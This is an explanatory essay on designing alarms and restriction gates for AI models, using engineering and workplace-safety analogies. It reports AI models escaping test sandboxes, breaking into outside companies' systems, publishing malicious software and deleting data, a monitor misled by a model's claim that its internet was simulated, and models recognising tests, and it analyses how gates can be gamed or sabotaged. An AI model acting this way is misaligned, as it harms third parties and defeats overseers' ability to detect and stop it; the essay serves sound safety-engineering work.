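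Anthropic searched its transcripts after its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access and contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million selected. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million, too low to cross any threshold on a mean. In all four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, so a monitor that ignored test sessions would also have missed them.

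### A reference level that moves with the model

Some gates compare each reading with a recent average instead of a fixed threshold so that they adapt to new users and new kinds of request, but they also adapt to a model that slowly gets worse.

Suppose the chatbot's weekly count of harmful requests fulfilled starts at 10 and rises by one every week. The alarm goes off if the count is more than 5 above an EMA of earlier counts, with α at 0.25. The EMA falls behind the count at first, but then rises at the same speed, and the gap between them settles at

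weekly rise / α = 1 / 0.25 = 4

The alarm therefore never goes off, although the count reaches 62 after a year. If the reference were fixed at 10, the alarm would go off in the sixth week. With the moving reference, a steady rise doesn't trigger the alarm if it is at most α times the permitted gap, which is 1.25 a week, or 65 a year. CUSUM with a fixed baseline tolerates a constant bias below its allowance, but this gate tolerates a bias that keeps growing.

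Comparing every model with its predecessor has the same weakness. If each release may be one point less safe than the last, safety can fall by 12 points over 12 releases without breaking the rule. In Anthropic's audit figures, the share of transcripts in which test awareness affected a choice rose from 32% for Opus 5 to 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. A rule against rises of ten points or more would have allowed every step if it compared each model with the previous one, but would have ruled out Mythos 5.2 if it used Opus 5 as a fixed reference.

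A fixed reference goes out of date for innocent reasons too, for example when more users start asking about chemistry. The developer can avoid much of this by keeping the approved version of the model and running it and the current version on the same current requests, as in the audit by Richter and colleagues described earlier. A change in the requests then affects both versions, so the comparison still shows whether the model has become worse. Similarly, a developer who replaces the grader can run the new one on old answers to see how much of a change in the score comes from the grader.

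Sometimes the reference has to move because the company has deliberately changed what the model should refuse or has retired the old version. A person should decide when to move it and record the date and the reason, because an automatic update would make the same change without anyone noticing.

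## Combining fast alarms with slow averages

An asymmetric gate uses one rule to restrict a model and another to lift the restriction. The first rule is a tripwire, which restricts the model after a single grave event. The second uses a slow average and lifts the restriction only after a long clean record.

A grave event is also much stronger evidence than a clean session. Suppose a safe model breaks into an outside computer system once in a million sessions, and a dangerous one does so once in a thousand. One break-in multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 1,000. A clean session lowers those odds by about 0.1%, so it takes roughly 6,900 clean sessions to cancel one break-in.

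Restricting an AI system can cut off the supply of readings. When a chatbot is withdrawn, for example, the public can no longer use it, so its clean record has to come from tests, a small group of users or replayed conversations.

### Two thresholds instead of one

If readings hover around a single threshold, the gate will keep switching on and off. A thermostat avoids this by turning the heating on at, say, 19 degrees and off at 21. Engineers call this gap hysteresis.

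Suppose the company from the opening section withdraws its chatbot when the chatbot fulfills more than 20 harmful test requests in a week. The table compares three rules for bringing it back.

| Week | Count | Return at 20 or below | Return below 15 | Return after three weeks in a row below 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | Running | Running | Running |
| 2 | 22 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
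| 3 | 19 | Running | Stopped | Stopped |
| 4 | 21 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| 5 | 18 | Running | Stopped | Stopped |
| 6 | 23 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| 7 | 17 | Running | Stopped | Stopped |
| 8 | 14 | Running | Running | Stopped |
| 9 | 13 | Running | Running | Stopped |
| 10 | 12 | Running | Running | Running |

The company withdraws the chatbot three times in six weeks with one threshold, but only once with two. The three-week requirement protects against a lucky reading. A chatbot whose true average is 20 will score below 15 in about one week in ten, but three weeks in a row only about one time in a thousand.

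Hysteresis also gives developers more reason to game the upper threshold. Under the first rule, a developer who secretly pushes the week 2 count down from 22 to 20 avoids losing one week of business. Under the third rule, a stop in week 2 lasts eight weeks, so avoiding it is worth much more.

### Google's paired windows

Engineers who keep websites running have long combined fast and slow signals. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* starts from a reliability target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The permitted 0.1% of failures is the error budget, and the burn rate is how fast the service uses it up. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. A total outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes.

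Google recommends raising an alert only when the burn rate is above a limit over both a long and a short window:

| Long window | Short window | Burn rate that both must exceed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | Page an engineer |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | Page an engineer |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | Open a ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | Open a ticket |

The first limit comes from a decision that losing 2% of the monthly budget in an hour justifies waking someone. A month has 720 hours, so 2% of the budget is 14.4 hours' worth. The long window filters out blips, and the short one shows whether the problem is still going on. Because of the short window, the alarm stops within about five minutes of engineers fixing the fault, instead of continuing for up to an hour.

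The pair still reacts quickly to severe faults. In a total outage, the one-hour average passes the limit after 52 seconds. Google advises against the simpler rule of alerting only after the error rate has stayed above a limit for an hour. Under that rule, a total outage would use 140% of the monthly budget before the alarm, and one minute below the limit would restart the hour. In Google's example of a ten-minute rule, a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten never triggers an alert, although each failure uses almost 12% of the budget.

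An AI gate should therefore not require an unbroken run of bad readings before it stops a model, because a developer could avoid the stop by producing one good reading at the right time. Requiring an unbroken run of clean readings makes more sense for lifting a restriction, since a bad reading then prolongs it. Google's short window keeps engineers from being called about a website that has already recovered. That purpose doesn't carry over to grave events, because a model that has broken into someone's computer is still the same model five minutes later.

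Some targets are too strict for any alarm to protect. If a service may fail only 0.001% of the time, a total outage uses up the month's allowance in 26 seconds, before most monitoring systems have raised an alert. Google suggests releasing each change to 1% of users first, so that a change that fails completely would take 43 minutes to use up the allowance. Likewise, if an AI model could cause intolerable harm within seconds, even a tripwire would be too slow, and the developer would have to limit what the model can reach.

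### Exposure limits for chemicals

Workplace safety rules combine fast and slow limits in a similar way. *Occupational Exposure Limits*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, lists three kinds of limits: one on average exposure over a workday of eight to ten hours, a short-term limit generally measured over 15 minutes, and a ceiling that exposure should not exceed at any time. A chemical may have one or more of these. Short-term limits and ceilings apply to chemicals whose toxic effects appear quickly.

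The US workplace regulator, OSHA, limits benzene exposure to an eight-hour average of 1 part per million (ppm) and a short-term level of 5 ppm, according to its *Permissible Exposure Limits*. Both limits are needed because each catches exposures that the other misses. A worker who breathes 30 ppm for 15 minutes and clean air for the rest of the day averages 0.94 ppm, which is within the daily limit even though the 15-minute exposure was six times the short-term limit. A worker who breathes 4 ppm all day never breaks the short-term limit but has four times the permitted average.

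A ceiling can be far above the permitted average. Oregon OSHA's *Adoption of Rules to Reduce Manganese Permissible Exposure Limit* (2021) reduced the eight-hour average for manganese to 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre and kept the ceiling at 5. A worker exposed at the ceiling would use up the day's allowance in less than ten minutes.

Enforcing a ceiling also requires a fast enough instrument. Where instantaneous monitoring is not feasible, OSHA requires employers to assess the ceiling as a 15-minute average. AI developers have the same problem with harms that only a slow investigation can identify. A rule for such harms can't trigger until the investigation identifies them, even if developers call it a tripwire.

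Exposure limits for a chemical depend on how it does harm, and limits for a chatbot can be set the same way. Mild flattery resembles a substance that builds up in the body, so a monthly average suits it. Detecting a burst of harmful answers after a faulty update requires averaging over minutes or hours. Working instructions for a nerve agent should have a ceiling of zero.

### OpenAI's 2026 monitoring and training pauses

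OpenAI's response to an escape in 2026 is the closest published example of an asymmetric gate for AI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

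By 18 August, OpenAI had set up a new procedure:

1. Probes run at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
2. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity.
3. If it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it issues a top-priority alert that pages the safety, security and research teams.
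4. If those teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In the fourth step, work pauses by default if a doubt is unresolved. Fortune (2026) describes the same rule. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and for tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's two-stage chat classifier, described earlier.

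Even if a monitor checks every token, up to an hour can pass between detecting a bad one and pausing the model. A model that produces 50 tokens a second would write 180,000 tokens in that time. That delay may be short enough to interrupt an attack that takes a day, but an attack that takes ten minutes would be over before anyone had read the alert.

OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it trained and tested on a smaller scale to collect more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models behave as intended. OpenAI said that run restarted on 28 August, although some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

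One incident was therefore enough for a broad stop, but the rule for lifting it was vague. OpenAI said it restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but it named no minimum period or number of clean runs. Its alignment evidence, published on 1 September, includes a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks and tempting security systems nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried. This is a large improvement, but even 100 tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. A model that recognises the test could also produce the same result.

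Another escape followed on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that an internal research model found a gap in internet address filtering, and that a kill switch failed. The escape came 23 days after the large run restarted, but may have been unrelated to it. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months.

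On 23 October OpenAI resumed training and internal use of these models but barred them from the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), adds that the ban will stay until OpenAI considers its safeguards sufficient. After the first escape, OpenAI had left connections open to some services, such as logging and identity checks. It later had AI agents attack the training environment, and they found flaws in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access.

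OpenAI thus lifted the second restriction only in part, which may be a better approach for other gates than stopping or resuming everything. If the main danger is that a model will attack outside systems, cutting its connection reduces that danger at once, while training can still produce the readings needed for a longer record. The failed kill switch is also a reason to test the stopping mechanism regularly, since an alarm is useful only if the mechanism works.

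### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

The four incidents Anthropic found among 481 million transcripts show which events a gate should never average away. They consisted of seven runs of hacking exercises, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. According to Anthropic, the exercises were meant to be offline, but a set-up mistake connected them to the internet.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account. An internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems.

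The Mythos 5 run had about 1,880 actions. The model reached the real internet at action 30, decided to publish the package between actions 60 and 69, and did so around action 1,400. An average harm score would have been close to zero for most of that time. A tripwire on any contact with an outside address would have gone off at action 30, almost 1,400 actions before the model published the package. It may therefore be best to set tripwires on early steps that are harmless in themselves but should be impossible in a properly sealed test.

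The list should also include using a stranger's credentials, publishing malicious code and deleting someone else's data. Many of these events leave traces in network or account records, so the alarm need not depend on the model's own description of what it was doing. Anthropic's offline monitor, also a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim in Mythos 5's written reasoning that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

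How quickly a system responds also depends on whether it counts consecutive or total alarms. Anthropic's auto mode, a safeguard for coding agents, checks each action before it happens and consults the user after three refusals in a row. It would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions but 7% of the internal model's. If refusals were independent, an agent with a 7% refusal rate would take about 3,100 actions on average to reach three refusals in a row, but only 43 to reach three in total. Real refusals probably cluster, which would narrow the difference. Counting total refusals would also interrupt long, harmless sessions more often, so the limit should depend on the number of actions.

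Anthropic had a stricter tripwire available in its hacking classifiers, which end a session after a single flagged turn. They would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic tested them on, but Anthropic does not use them in hacking tests because they flag so much of the legitimate work there. They would have stopped these runs within the first 7,000 tokens, apparently because the instructions described a hacking exercise. A tripwire for such tests has to flag only hacking that goes outside the exercise.

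The internal research model's behaviour also shows why one good action should not lift a restriction. The model ended its attack once it had identified its target as real, but when Anthropic reran it from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

### How long the window has to be

A gate still needs an average for approving a model, and the length of the window depends on what manipulation costs. Suppose wrongful approval is worth 100 to a developer, manipulating one reading costs 10, and the developer has to manipulate every reading in the window. With ten readings, the manipulation costs as much as it gains, so the window must have at least 11. In general:

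readings in window > value of wrongful approval / cost of manipulating one reading

If the same average is also used to detect a sudden change for the worse, a longer window delays detection. With the threshold halfway between the old and new levels, an average of ten readings reaches it at the fifth reading after the change, and an average of 11 passes it at the sixth. A tripwire shortens the delay if the change produces grave events. The last column below assumes that each reading after the change has a 50% chance of setting off the tripwire.

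| Cost of manipulating one reading | Shortest window, in readings | Delay with the average alone | Average delay with the tripwire added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 21 | 11 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 101 | 51 | 2.0 |
| 0 | No window is long enough | – | – |

If the worse model does 20 units of harm between readings, the tripwire cuts the loss in the second row from 120 to about 40. It also makes the delay almost independent of the window's length, so a designer can lengthen the window to deter gaming without waiting much longer to stop a dangerous model. But if each reading has only a 10% chance of setting off the tripwire, the delay in the second row falls only from 6 readings to 4.7. The gate would also need a CUSUM to catch a slow decline that produces no grave events.

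The required window is longer if the developer can concentrate the manipulation in a few readings. If the model is 10 points short of the threshold and the developer can lift one reading by 30, the developer needs to manipulate only a third of the readings, so the window must contain at least 31 readings. Audits shorten the required window. If each manipulated reading carries a 10% chance that an auditor will notice and refuse approval, a window of seven is enough to make gaming unprofitable in the original example, even without a fine.

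In the last row, a window of 1,000 readings is no better than a window of one. The same is true if the developer spends 30 once on a trick that works on every later test, because the total stays at 30 however long the window is. This row also covers a model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them. A tripwire based only on those tests would miss its misbehaviour too.

All these prices are invented, so a designer can only guess which row applies.

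### False stops, ignored alarms and sabotage

Grave events are so rare that even a very accurate tripwire may raise mostly false alarms. At Anthropic's rate of one incident in about 120 million transcripts, a tripwire that went off wrongly once in a million transcripts would raise about 120 false alarms for each real one. A company that halted a training run for two weeks after each alarm would soon switch the tripwire off. It would be more sustainable to stop only the affected session at first, stop the whole run if a quick check failed to explain the alarm, and withdraw the model only after confirming a grave event.

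Even small stops annoy users. When OpenAI announced Astra's safeguards, it warned that they would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks that seemed unrelated to hacking. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

People also learn to ignore frequent alarms. Google describes a simple rule that could send engineers 144 alerts a day while the service still met its monthly target. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that OpenAI's earlier monitor for its internal coding agents checked tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts and none of the highest severity. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to read. But a monitor that raises few alerts may also be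 missing problems, and IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how often this happens in real use.

The pressure to dismiss an alarm will be strongest when stopping is expensive, as with a company's largest training run, and a half-hour deadline may add to it. Anthropic first described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, and concluded only after weeks of study that the models' behaviour had been misaligned. Thirty minutes may be long enough to check whether a model contacted an outside computer, but it is too short to establish why. A sensible rule would let staff dismiss an alarm only if they can show that the event did not happen, and would have someone with no stake in the schedule review the dismissals later.

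A publicly known tripwire lets outsiders stop a model on purpose. Suppose one harmful answer is enough to get a chatbot withdrawn, and each attempt to obtain one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. A competitor or prankster who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding.

The rule for lifting the restriction can be abused in the same way. Suppose the chatbot is back in limited use, its weekly count of harmful answers is normally 10, and the company will lift the restriction after three weeks in a row below 15. An outsider can keep the restriction in place by adding five harmful answers every third week, or 20 in 12 weeks. If the company instead requires a 12-week average below 15, the outsider has to add 60. An average is harder to sabotage than an unbroken streak, for the same reason that it is harder to game.

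The company can limit the damage by suspending the attacker's account first and reserving a full withdrawal for the gravest events. It should not ignore a grave event merely because someone provoked it, since if a prankster can obtain working instructions for a nerve agent, a person who intends to use them can too.
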